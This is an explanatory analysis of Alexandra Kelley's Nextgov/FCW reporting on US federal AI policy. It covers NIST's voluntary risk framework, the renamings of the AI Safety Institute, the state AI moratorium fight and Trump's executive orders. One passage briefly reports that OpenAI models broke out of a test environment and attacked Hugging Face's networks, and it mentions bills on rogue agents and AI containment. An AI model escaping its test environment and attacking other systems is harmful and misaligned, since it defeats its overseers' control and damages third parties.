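# Recurring themes in Alexandra Kelley's reporting on US federal AI policy

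## What does Alexandra Kelley cover, and whom does she quote?

Alexandra Kelley is a reporter in Washington, DC, who covers emerging technology for Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication about technology in the US government. Most of her recent work is about artificial intelligence, but she also writes about quantum computing, cybersecurity and data privacy. She came from The Hill, a political news outlet, where she covered breaking news, including Big Tech, the economy and the coronavirus pandemic. According to *Alexandra Kelley*, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's profile of her as a Transatlantic Media Fellow, she also worked at Market News International and graduated from Kenyon College in 2017 with a degree in English.

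Kelley's readers mostly work for the federal government or sell to it. Careers in Government's *Nextgov* reproduces the publication's description of itself as a resource for "federal technology decision makers". One of her 2026 stories announces that a Microsoft data platform has become available to certain government cloud customers, which mainly interests people who buy such platforms or compete to supply them.

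Kelley writes news, so the opinions in her articles belong to the people she quotes. But she chooses her subjects and whom to quote, and patterns in those choices can show up across many articles.

### Who can do what about AI

Much of her reporting turns on who in Washington can require something of an AI company and who can only recommend it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate AI companies. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that would direct NIST to publish standards, guidelines and best practices for securing AI agents, which are systems that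 carry out tasks on their own. NIST's standards bind a company only if a law or contract requires the company to follow them.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates technology policy across agencies. It cannot pass laws or fine anyone, but it can set the agenda. For example, in July 2025 its head, Michael Kratsios, promised more than 90 AI policy actions over the following year, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

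Congress can write binding, enforceable rules and replace state law with federal law, which is called preemption. It also controls agency budgets, holds hearings and investigates companies. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, is an attempt at binding rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a national framework for advanced AI. Congress can also use its power by refusing to act. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that by December 2025 Congress had twice rejected efforts to preempt state AI laws, and the administration turned to executive action instead.

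An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it cannot give an agency a power that the agency lacks under the law, and a later president can revoke it. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI guardrails on his first day back in office. PBS's *Trump reveals AI action plan shaped by his tech supporters* reports that six months later he signed three AI orders, on technology exports, "woke" AI and faster permits for AI construction.

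### The forms her articles take

Kelley bases many of her stories on official documents, including Homeland Security guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report on bias in financial firms' AI, and a statement in which three intelligence agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale "distillation", the training of one model on the outputs of another. She also covers hearings and public events, and these stories may need little material. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), a copy of one of her Nextgov stories, consists of remarks by a congressman and a company's policy manager at a Washington think tank, along with her account of the bill they were discussing and of a letter the congressman had signed.

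Stories from unnamed people are rarer. Only three headlines on Kelley's author pages at Nextgov and three sister publications cite "people familiar" or "sources". Two of those stories concern job cuts, at the cybersecurity agency CISA and at the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile. The third is about AI policy, specifically a disagreement among senior members of the Senate Commerce Committee over safety-testing language in a bill still in development. Anonymity is useful there because negotiators have reasons not to describe an unfinished bill on the record, but it means readers can't check the account against a transcript, as they usually can for a hearing.

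Kelley's most regular feature is "Tech bills of the week", a roundup of newly proposed legislation that she writes sometimes alone and sometimes with her colleague Edward Graham. One instalment from late summer 2026 led with a bill to ban work on superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Another covered labels for sponsored content in AI tools. Including a bill in the roundup doesn't mean Kelley expects or wants it to pass.

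### Twenty articles from late summer 2026

Her author page at Nextgov/FCW lists her 20 most recent articles. Thirteen are labeled Artificial Intelligence, five Policy, one Acquisition and one Emerging Tech. Those labels understate how much she covers AI, because four of the five Policy pieces and the Acquisition piece also mention it in the headline or the one-sentence summary under it. The only two of the 20 that don't are a story about quantum security and a roundup of bills on rent-setting algorithms and data centers.

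All 20 stories appear to date from August and September 2026. Kelley's newest story covers lawmakers' demand that the House speaker cancel a recess because of AI, which Solender (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 11 September. Another covers Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dates to 10 September. The August story about the FRONTIER Act is near the bottom of the page. The list therefore covers a few weeks of an unusually busy time, soon after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face.

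Going by headline and summary, 11 of the 20 articles focus on members of Congress or their bills, and five on federal agencies. The other four concern the president, a court ruling, a company's product and an advocacy group. None of the headlines or summaries mentions NIST.

The page lists Kelley as a Staff Correspondent. A limited search found no later bylines, so it is uncertain whether she still held the post in December 2026. Nextgov continued to cover AI. *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026), published in October, describes background checks at the Transportation Department. Articles that Graham or other colleagues wrote without Kelley cover the same beat but are not evidence of her choices, and the counts here exclude them.

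### What the other archives add

Three sister publications of Nextgov republish Kelley's work: Route Fifty, Defense One and Government Executive. Each has an author page for her with 20 entries, which makes 80 entries with Nextgov's own list. At least three stories appear on two sites, so the pages list at most 77 different articles, dating from the Biden years to September 2026. All four pages are partial, and the editors of each sister site choose the stories that will interest their own readers.

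Route Fifty serves state and local officials, and ten of its 20 entries deal with state AI regulation, including several on the proposed moratorium on enforcing it. Only one entry on the Nextgov list deals with state regulation. On the Defense One list, 14 entries centre on federal departments, their research arms or the national laboratories, and one centres on Congress. The Defense One list ends in September 2025 and the Nextgov list is from 2026, so Kelley may have moved from covering agencies to covering Congress. But two sets of editors picking for different audiences would produce much the same contrast.

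Headlines and summaries are also weak evidence of Kelley's tone, because an editor may have written them. When the Pentagon cut the staff of its technical information center to 40, what appears to be the same story ran under her byline in two outlets. Defense One's headline was about the Pentagon slashing staff "by nearly 80%", while Government Executive ran a milder headline and a summary quoting a Pentagon spokesperson on the office's "core statutory mission". Summaries are still good evidence of which subjects she covered.

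### Whom she quotes

Determining whom Kelley quotes requires complete articles. Two with her confirmed byline allow a full count: Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) and the story about the FRONTIER Act. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) fits her beat, but her byline is unconfirmed, so it has a separate column.

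| People quoted | Defense One, August 2026 | Route Fifty, July 2025 | Nextgov/FCW, January 2023 (byline unconfirmed) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Agency and White House officials | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Company representatives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Advocacy groups | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Academics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sample is only ten people. Without the 2023 article, it has six, four of them members of Congress and none of them officials. The order of the rows is therefore weak evidence about her work as a whole, though it matches the larger tally of headlines, in which Congress comes first and agencies second.

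None of the ten quotations shows any sign of coming from a one-to-one interview. The moratorium story quotes four people, all from written statements, and Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz sent theirs directly to Nextgov. The FRONTIER Act story quotes two people speaking at a public event, and the 2023 article draws on the framework's launch. Relying on statements and events is ordinary practice for fast news about government, and it favours people who have a press office or an invitation to a panel.

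Few people recur, in the sense that at least two articles quote or centre on them. Trump clearly does. The clearest case in Congress is Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Kelley quotes him on the moratorium, and an earlier story reports that he and Senator Chuck Schumer asked the White House budget office for rules against algorithmic bias. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is a weaker case. He is one of two lawmakers behind a proposed select committee on AI in a 2026 story, and one of three co-chairs of the Democratic group in Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). He also appears in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), but Kelley's byline on that article is unconfirmed too.

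Kratsios very probably appears in more than one of Kelley's stories. One headline attributes to him a plan to feed all federal data into AI models. In another, House Democrats question a "White House tech lead", a description that fits him and hardly anyone else.

Other likely names appear too rarely to count as regular sources. One story centres on Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Representative Lori Trahan. In it, he says the moratorium is not a long-term solution. The August article names him as a sponsor but does not quote him. Given his part in AI legislation, he would probably qualify if the articles were more complete. Representative Zoe Lofgren speaks in the 2023 article and appears in another as an ex officio member of the Democratic commission, which is too little even if Kelley wrote both. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, and Alondra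 Nelson, then at OSTP, appear only in the 2023 article. Elham Tabassi, the NIST scientist who led work on the AI RMF, is never named. She could be the unnamed NIST official whom Kelley quotes in a story about a shared dictionary of AI terms, but nothing confirms it.

The lawmakers she returns to mostly served on the House AI task force, a group any reporter on this beat would need to cover. Her headlines and summaries name five House members in connection with AI: Obernolte, Lieu, Bill Foster, Rich McCormick and Suhas Subramanyam. The first four appear on the 24-member task force roster that FedScoop published. Subramanyam entered Congress in 2025, after the task force had finished its work.

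Academics and unions seldom appear. Across the 80 entries, only one story centres on a union, which represents teachers, and only one on academic or clinical experts, the psychologists who testified to Congress about chatbots and adolescents. Three stories centre on advocacy groups or other nonprofits: Americans for Responsible Innovation opening a state-level arm, Democracy Forward suing agencies for records of their AI use, and a coalition asking the budget office to keep Elon Musk's Grok model out of federal work. State officials rarely appear outside Route Fifty.

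Kelley's beat explains much of this. Federal technology managers need to know what Congress and the agencies will do next, and a professor's view rarely changes that. Both exceptions fit this explanation, since the psychologists were witnesses at a congressional hearing and the teachers' union made news by giving up on Washington and turning to the states. But the beat does not explain everything, because unions represent many of the federal employees who must use AI tools, and university researchers study the risks that the bills address. Her reliance on statements and panels is probably another cause. In the moratorium story, she writes that "policy experts" had consistently criticised the measure, and the one she quotes is Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group that had put out a statement on the vote.

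## How does she report voluntary standards and the role of NIST?

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, after 18 months of work. Nextgov/FCW's launch report explained the framework function by function. The byline on that report is unconfirmed, as are those on most of Nextgov's NIST coverage, so these articles show how Kelley's publication treats voluntary standards, but only sometimes how she does. Kelley certainly wrote a July 2026 story about a new testing platform.

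### Four functions and no penalties

The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a federal agency wants to buy software that ranks job applicants.

1. Govern is the foundation, a culture of risk prevention across the organisation. The agency might decide who answers for the software and who can cancel the purchase.
2. Map puts the risks in context, alongside the system's purpose and its limits. The agency would write down which jobs it wants the software for, and which applicants the software might wrongly reject.
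3. Measure establishes how the system actually behaves, through software tests, outside experts and feedback from users. The agency could run old applications through the software and compare how often it recommends men and women with similar records.
4. Manage means putting money and staff into reducing the risks, and keeping the safeguards running. If the software favours men, the agency could demand a fix or have a person review every rejection.

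Nextgov also quotes the framework's warning that metrics may reflect "factors unrelated to the underlying impact". For example, if the agency judges the software by how closely its rankings match supervisors' past ratings, it will partly be measuring those supervisors' preferences.

The agency could also skip all four steps. Nextgov reports that the framework is voluntary, "with no penalties or rewards associated with its adoption". Laws against discrimination in hiring would still apply to the agency, but NIST could not penalise it. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, could only ask organisations to use the framework and send comments, which NIST accepted until 27 February.

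The article presents this arrangement as popular. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, and Frank Lucas, a Republican, both sent congratulations to the launch event. Navrina Singh, who runs the AI startup Credo AI and sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee, said most of her customers wanted a way to put responsible AI into practice. Nobody in the article objects. But the speakers came from the launch, and most had reasons to welcome the framework: Locascio ran the agency that wrote it, Alondra Nelson's White House office had advised extensively on it, and Singh had customers who wanted help applying it. These endorsements show that the framework had support in both parties and in business, but they are weak evidence of how many organisations would use it.

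### The drafts and the Blueprint

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework was voluntary from the start. In its first request for public comment, NIST (2021) said Congress had directed it to develop the guidance, which would be "for voluntary use". NIST published an initial draft in March 2022, took comments until 29 April and scheduled a three-day workshop. The second draft called its approach "risk-based, non-prescriptive, law- and regulation-agnostic", according to Wiley Connect's *NIST Is Taking Critical Steps Towards an AI Risk Management Framework*. An organisation could therefore use the framework whatever laws applied to its business. A search found no article by Kelley on either draft.

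It also didn't find one on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which OSTP published between the second draft and the launch. *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022) presented it as a guide to designing and using automated systems in ways that protect the public's rights. The first of its five principles calls for testing systems before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. The Blueprint came from the White House and gave NIST no power over anyone. JD Supra noted that it was nonbinding and wasn't government policy, though many of its provisions reflected protections already in the Constitution or in existing law. Courts could enforce only those existing protections. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* objected that a nonbinding roadmap leaves it unclear how anyone will face consequences for harm.

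Nextgov's launch report mentions the Blueprint only for comparison. Nelson says both documents put people first, and the reporter adds that both are voluntary.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST much more to do. Axios (2024) reported that the order placed 150 requirements on federal agencies, and industry sources told Axios that NIST had the heaviest workload. NIST is a small agency, and Government Executive questioned its capacity in the headline *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024). Kelley's byline on that article is unconfirmed.

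The order led to the US AI Safety Institute, which opened within NIST in February 2024. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, not to be confused with the reporter, Alexandra Kelley. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024) quotes only the director, who describes three areas of work: building test beds for AI models, finding and fixing problems in how models function, and writing guidance on AI-generated content. The work on guidance included research on watermarks that would identify content as synthetic. She also wanted to work with similar institutes in Japan and the United Kingdom, partly so that companies would face compatible guidance in different countries.

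The institute could not require a company to hand over a model, so it depended on agreements. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. Other companies helped with its guidelines. Fortune (2025) reports that Google, Apple and Meta were among those that signed up, and that Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not.

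In February 2025 the institute faced staff cuts that could have ended it, because most of its employees were still on probation. In Fortune, Alexandra Reeve Givens, an advocate whom Kelley quotes in her story on the state AI moratorium, objected that closing the institute "would undermine efforts to make sure that AI tools are safe and effective" and would do nothing for the competitiveness of American companies.

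In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), whose byline is also unconfirmed, reports that CAISI would keep testing models and writing guidance, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would also argue against foreign regulation of American technology. The list of CAISI's tasks does not include watermarking, which was prominent in 2024.

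Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but the office had no power to limit anyone. The article doesn't point this out, although it says that CAISI's agreements with developers would be voluntary. It also doesn't quote any critics of the change.

Carvao (2025) criticised the renaming in an opinion piece, arguing that it marked a turn from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation and speed. FedScoop agreed that the new name signalled a shift away from "safety", but found that the center's primary role looked more or less the same. The two readings are compatible, because the government's priorities changed while the testing continued and companies remained as free to refuse it as before.

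### The testing platform of July 2026

In *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, which Defense One republished, Kelley (2026) reported on the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST's way of testing AI models on data they have never seen. Organisations submit non-public datasets, each with a task suited to the data, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in an isolated environment and scores them all the same way. The first tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the first evaluations were to begin in August 2026.

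Keeping the test data secret matters because developers train models on enormous collections of text and images. If the test questions are in the training data, a model can score well by memorising the answers. NIST (2026) gives this contamination as the reason for the isolated environment.

Kelley describes AITE as voluntary and focused on safety analysis, and calls it the latest step in the Trump administration's strategy of advancing model safety by having companies submit their models by choice. In its overview, NIST instead describes the purpose as evaluating performance on a variety of meaningful tasks, and genomics images are not obviously a safety test. Kelley's emphasis on safety probably comes from the wider context she supplies, particularly a renegotiated May 2026 agreement that lets CAISI evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That context is useful to federal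 readers, but it makes AITE sound more like a test of dangerous models than it appears to be.

She quotes a press release but no named person. This fits a pattern in Nextgov's coverage of NIST. The reports on the framework's launch, the institute's plans, its renaming and AITE all explain clearly what NIST will do, but none quotes anyone who thinks voluntary measures are too weak.

### Is NIST central to her coverage?

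Kelley's headlines suggest that voluntary standards and NIST's role are not a recurring theme in her reporting. None of the 60 headlines and summaries on her author pages at Nextgov/FCW, Route Fifty and Government Executive names NIST, its AI Risk Management Framework or its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The dates weaken this evidence, though. The AITE story appeared on 27 July 2026, and the Nextgov page starts with stories from August, so a slightly longer list would have included a headline about NIST. Editors selected the stories on the other two pages. An older story, on a shared dictionary of AI terms, quotes a NIST official, so her reporting on the agency goes beyond AITE.

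Kelley's colleagues also cover the subject. In August 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary model-testing program. A month later, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) covered the White House's agreement with AI companies.

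| Subject of Nextgov story | Date | Byline |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the AI RMF | January 2023 | Unconfirmed |
| Plans of the AI Safety Institute | March 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| NIST's funding | May 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| Renaming of the institute as CAISI | June 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| NIST's testing platform | July 2026 | Alexandra Kelley |
| The NSA's role in model testing | August 2026 | David DiMolfetta |
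| White House accord with AI companies | September 2026 | Christian Robles |

Kelley may have written some or all of the four unconfirmed stories. If she did, NIST was one of her regular subjects for years. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether she was especially interested in NIST or covered it because of its importance in Washington, since any reporter on this beat would have written about it. Lawfare traces the agency's AI duties back to 2019, when Trump told it to create technical standards, and Biden then added more duties.

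Most of Kelley's listed Nextgov stories from August and September 2026 are about Congress, and in one of them the FBI's director asks for access to the latest models. Some of the bills, such as the Stop Rogue AI Act, would give NIST new work, so a story about Congress can be partly about NIST even if the headline doesn't name it. The evidence supports saying that NIST recurs in Nextgov's coverage and appears in some of Kelley's, but not that it is central to her work or that she lost interest in it.

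### Are voluntary standards enough?

Supporters of voluntary standards often cite NIST's expertise first. In Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that NIST serves every part of government and might be "one of the more efficient ways to actually deliver those technical services". NIST gets much of its knowledge from outside, and in written testimony to Congress, Tabassi tied its partnerships with industry and universities to its status as a non-regulatory agency. The implied argument is that companies will disclose their systems' faults more readily to a scientist than to an inspector.

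In a recent example of this cooperation, CAISI worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a test of how AI models handle chemistry questions that could serve good or bad ends. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry, and experts curated 600 questions. Scale then ran the test on about 30 leading models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The more worrying result was that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. A regulator might order a developer to fix that, but CAISI can only publish the finding. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that policy decisions have to remain with the government and that his company could build many more such tests.

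Speed is a less convincing advantage of voluntary standards. NIST took 18 months to write the AI RMF, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two months before NIST finished it. NIST was still faster than Congress, where the FRONTIER Act remained a bill in August 2026. Voluntary guidance is also easier to change because NIST can revise it without a vote.

The main argument against voluntary standards is that the organisations most in need of them can ignore them. xAI stayed out of the AI Safety Institute's early work but was one of the three companies in the May 2026 agreement. NIST had no lawful way to bring it in sooner. Outsiders also have difficulty finding out who is taking part. For example, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined the new testing program.

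NIST's funding is another weakness. In Nextgov/FCW's *NIST’s emerging tech work will be ‘very difficult’ without sustained funding* (2024), Lofgren calls a 10% cut to NIST's budget "devastating", and Locascio tells a House committee that "we can do more with more". NIST requested just under $1.5 billion for the following year, including $50 million (a little over 3%) for its tasks under Biden's AI order. Because NIST cannot compel companies to cooperate, it has to give them a reason to, which is difficult if it lacks the staff to test their models.

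People in Kelley's stories who wanted something firmer than voluntary standards tended to look beyond NIST. Senators Markey and Schumer asked the White House budget office for rules on algorithmic bias, and teachers' unions turned to state legislators and companies. Ted Lieu, by contrast, asked at a 2023 hearing why the budget office needed to write AI guidance for agencies when NIST's AI RMF already existed, and warned against "reinventing the wheel", Akin Gump reports. But the budget office can require agencies to adopt safeguards that NIST can only recommend.

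Government purchasing can give voluntary standards some force, though only over companies that want government business. In March 2026, CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, announced that they would develop tests to evaluate AI systems before agencies use them. The agency with the hiring software could then make a good result a condition of the contract. The vendor could still refuse the test, but it would lose the sale.

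### NIST's position in late 2026

The AI RMF is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a note now at the top of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The ease of revising voluntary guidance is therefore also a drawback, because a president can redirect it as quickly as NIST can improve it. A search found no story by Kelley about this revision. She did cover the budget office's related instructions to agencies on keeping "woke" outputs out of the language models they buy.

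On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stayed the same for now. By late October CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST now describes its work as building a "super intelligence testing and evaluation ecosystem". The center gained no evident new powers with the name and still works through research agreements and models that companies choose to submit. No story by Kelley on this renaming turned up either.

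The White House unveiled its accord with AI companies on the day of the order. The accord is also voluntary. Robles reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

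## What does her coverage show about change between administrations?

Kelley's confirmed articles cover Trump's second term much more than the change from Biden to Trump. Searches found no articles with her confirmed byline on Biden's AI order of October 2023, Trump's revocation of it in January 2025 or his AI Action Plan of July 2025. Other reports and official documents show how the policies differed, but not how she covered the difference. The best evidence of her own reporting is seven articles about state AI laws, published from May 2025 to March 2026, that Route Fifty lists under her name.

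### Biden's order and what replaced it

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden's main order on AI, opens with the technology's "promise and peril" and lists fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and threats to national security among the perils. Defense One's *Agencies get marching orders as White House issues AI-safety directive* (2023), whose byline is unconfirmed, describes how Biden divided the work among agencies. NIST would draft standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and the Department of Homeland Security would apply those standards to critical infrastructure. The National Science Foundation would develop cryptographic tools to protect private data.

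The order also required developers of the most powerful systems to give the government their safety test results. To compel them, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur who favours stricter regulation, wrote in his newsletter that companies would look for loopholes. He also objected that they had to share only the results of their own internal tests, however bad the risks might be.

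Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on 20 January 2025, along with nearly 80 other Biden-era actions. Washington Technology's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025), another report without a confirmed byline, notes that the 2024 Republican platform had called the order "dangerous". Trump signed a replacement on 23 January. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) summarises it as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced models. The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July, with three more executive orders.

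| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's orders, January 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Gain the benefits of AI while limiting fraud, discrimination, job losses and security risks | Sustain American "global AI dominance" | Win a race for dominance, mainly against China, by removing regulatory barriers |
| Agencies given work | NIST, NSF and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and State, among others | Senior officials, who were to undo Biden's measures | Commerce and State on exports, NIST on revising the AI RMF, and all agencies on buying language models |
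| Instruments | Compulsory reports from developers, technical standards, rules for federal use of AI | Revocation | Executive orders, purchasing conditions, withholding AI funds from states with "burdensome" AI rules |

The plan threatened to withhold money from states, but Construction Dive reports that the federal government was not to interfere with "prudent laws" that didn't unduly restrict innovation. Much of the dispute Kelley followed was about which state laws counted as prudent and who would decide.

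### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 29–24 to advance a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their AI laws. Democrats tried to remove it, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.

Representative Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, defended the moratorium at an event on 21 May. Kelley reports in Route Fifty's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regs aims to level the playing field* (2025) that he argued a company with a good product in one state would face different rules in the next and end up in "regulatory purgatory". He thought this would especially hurt small developers, and he expected Congress to settle on national guardrails eventually.

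Kelley contrasted this with a letter from more than 140 consumer protection groups, who argued that states were already acting on well-documented harms such as algorithmic discrimination. She also quoted Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. He thought the moratorium would block laws like Colorado's AI Act, which singles out high-risk systems, but was less sure how it would affect states' rules for their own use of AI.

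Kelley also spoke to McCormick on the sidelines, where he asked how Congress could write laws that a judge or jury could interpret. She did the same with another congressman in February 2026. The three articles used for the earlier count of her sources show no sign of such conversations, so that count understates how much of her material comes from her own questions.

The House passed the moratorium the morning after McCormick spoke, as part of Trump's budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to save it by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, over a five-year version, but the talks failed. Blackburn then joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July.

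Blackburn's main reason was that the language would not protect those who most needed protection from AI abuses, including children and Tennessee's musicians and other creators. Route Fifty gives Tennessee's laws on deepfakes and AI in education as examples of laws the state might have had to stop enforcing. Markey accused the moratorium's supporters of serving "Big Tech billionaires". Cruz had argued that the moratorium would help small businesses and keep the left from pushing a "woke social agenda" through AI regulation.

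The 99-1 vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reports that Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate, voted to remove it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

By then the Senate version was also milder than the word "moratorium" suggests. Kelley wrote that states enforcing AI laws would have risked losing federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband. Insurance Journal (2025) describes a narrower penalty, under which those states could not have used a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund.

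A letter from 17 Republican governors is better evidence of the party's division than the vote. They wrote in late June that they supported the budget bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but refused to give up their states' power to protect citizens. Rep. McCormick said in July that he would keep pushing for the moratorium "100%", according to Route Fifty's *Congress’ AI moratorium isn’t dead yet, Rep. McCormick says* (2025). That article is not on Kelley's author page, so a colleague probably wrote it.

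### The December order

Republicans tried again in December 2025, this time through a defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December.

Kelley's opening sentence in Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) describes an order "to federally preempt" state AI regulations. This makes it sound stronger than it was, because a president cannot cancel a state law by signing an order. The rest of her article explains the actual steps:

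1. Within 90 days, the Commerce secretary would identify state laws that interfered with federal AI policy.
2. A new AI Litigation Task Force under the attorney general would challenge those laws.
3. Commerce would withhold some federal broadband grants from states with "onerous" laws.
4. The White House AI adviser, David Sacks, and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
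5. Sacks and the president's science adviser would draft recommendations for a law in Congress.

The article quotes two opponents and three supporters. Representative Zoe Lofgren said Trump should work with both parties in Congress if he wanted to fix contradictory state laws. The trade association NetChoice argued that startups would struggle with "a 50-state patchwork of red tape". Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics also welcomed the order, but wanted states to keep their traditional authority over fraud, privacy and consumer protection.

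None of the five is a Republican politician. The only hint of division within the party comes from Sacha Haworth, a critic of the technology industry, who said the order put Trump at odds with his "AI-skeptic MAGA base". Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) made that division much clearer. It reported that populists in Trump's movement had sent the White House two alternative drafts that week but failed to change the order.

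### Two Republicans in February 2026

Kelley's next stories emphasized the division among Republicans. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), she wrote that the moratorium had "fractured typical party lines", with Cruz and McCormick on one side and Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri on the other.

The lawmaker in the headline is Jay Obernolte, later a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. He told an industry conference that the moratorium began as a "messaging amendment" and that he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. He said it was meant to make the federal government "go first" and define which parts of AI policy belonged to the states. He wanted Congress to preempt state laws and write federal rules in the same bill, without another moratorium.

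Obernolte gave this account after the moratorium had failed, and its ten-year term was long for a stopgap. McCormick had also defended it as a policy in its own right. Kelley summarised the opponents' objections but quoted nobody who disputed Obernolte's account.

On 19 February Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, defended state AI laws at a *Politico* event in Washington. He accepted that the country needed to compete with China in building models, but said he would get involved once companies "start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". Kelley wrote in Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026) that his comments added to "the friction within the Republican Party".

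Her report omits an important reason for Cox's complaint. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that the White House had sent Utah a memo opposing an AI child safety bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia and calling it "unfixable". Without the memo, Cox appears to be making a general point about states' rights.

The memo also shows how little the December order's exemptions guaranteed. In her December article, Kelley correctly states that child safety laws were exempt from the preemption that the White House would recommend to Congress. In her article on Obernolte, she describes them simply as exceptions to the order. The difference matters because the narrower exemption did not stop the administration from opposing a child safety bill by other means.

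### Seven recommendations to Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its recommendations in seven parts: child protection, communities, creators' rights, free speech, innovation, workforce education and preemption of "cumbersome" state laws. Nextgov/FCW's *White House releases regulatory vision for AI* (2026) reports that states would keep control of their own use of AI and of matters they were uniquely suited to govern. Congress would create no new AI regulator and leave oversight to existing agencies, each in its own sector.

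House Republican leaders promised support the same morning. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the framework "open season on the American public". He objected that it would block state laws while urging Congress not to create "open-ended" liability for AI companies over harms to children. This argument is stronger than a general defence of states' rights because it also applies to Obernolte's plan. Preempting state laws and passing federal ones together protects people only if the federal rules are strong enough to replace the state laws.

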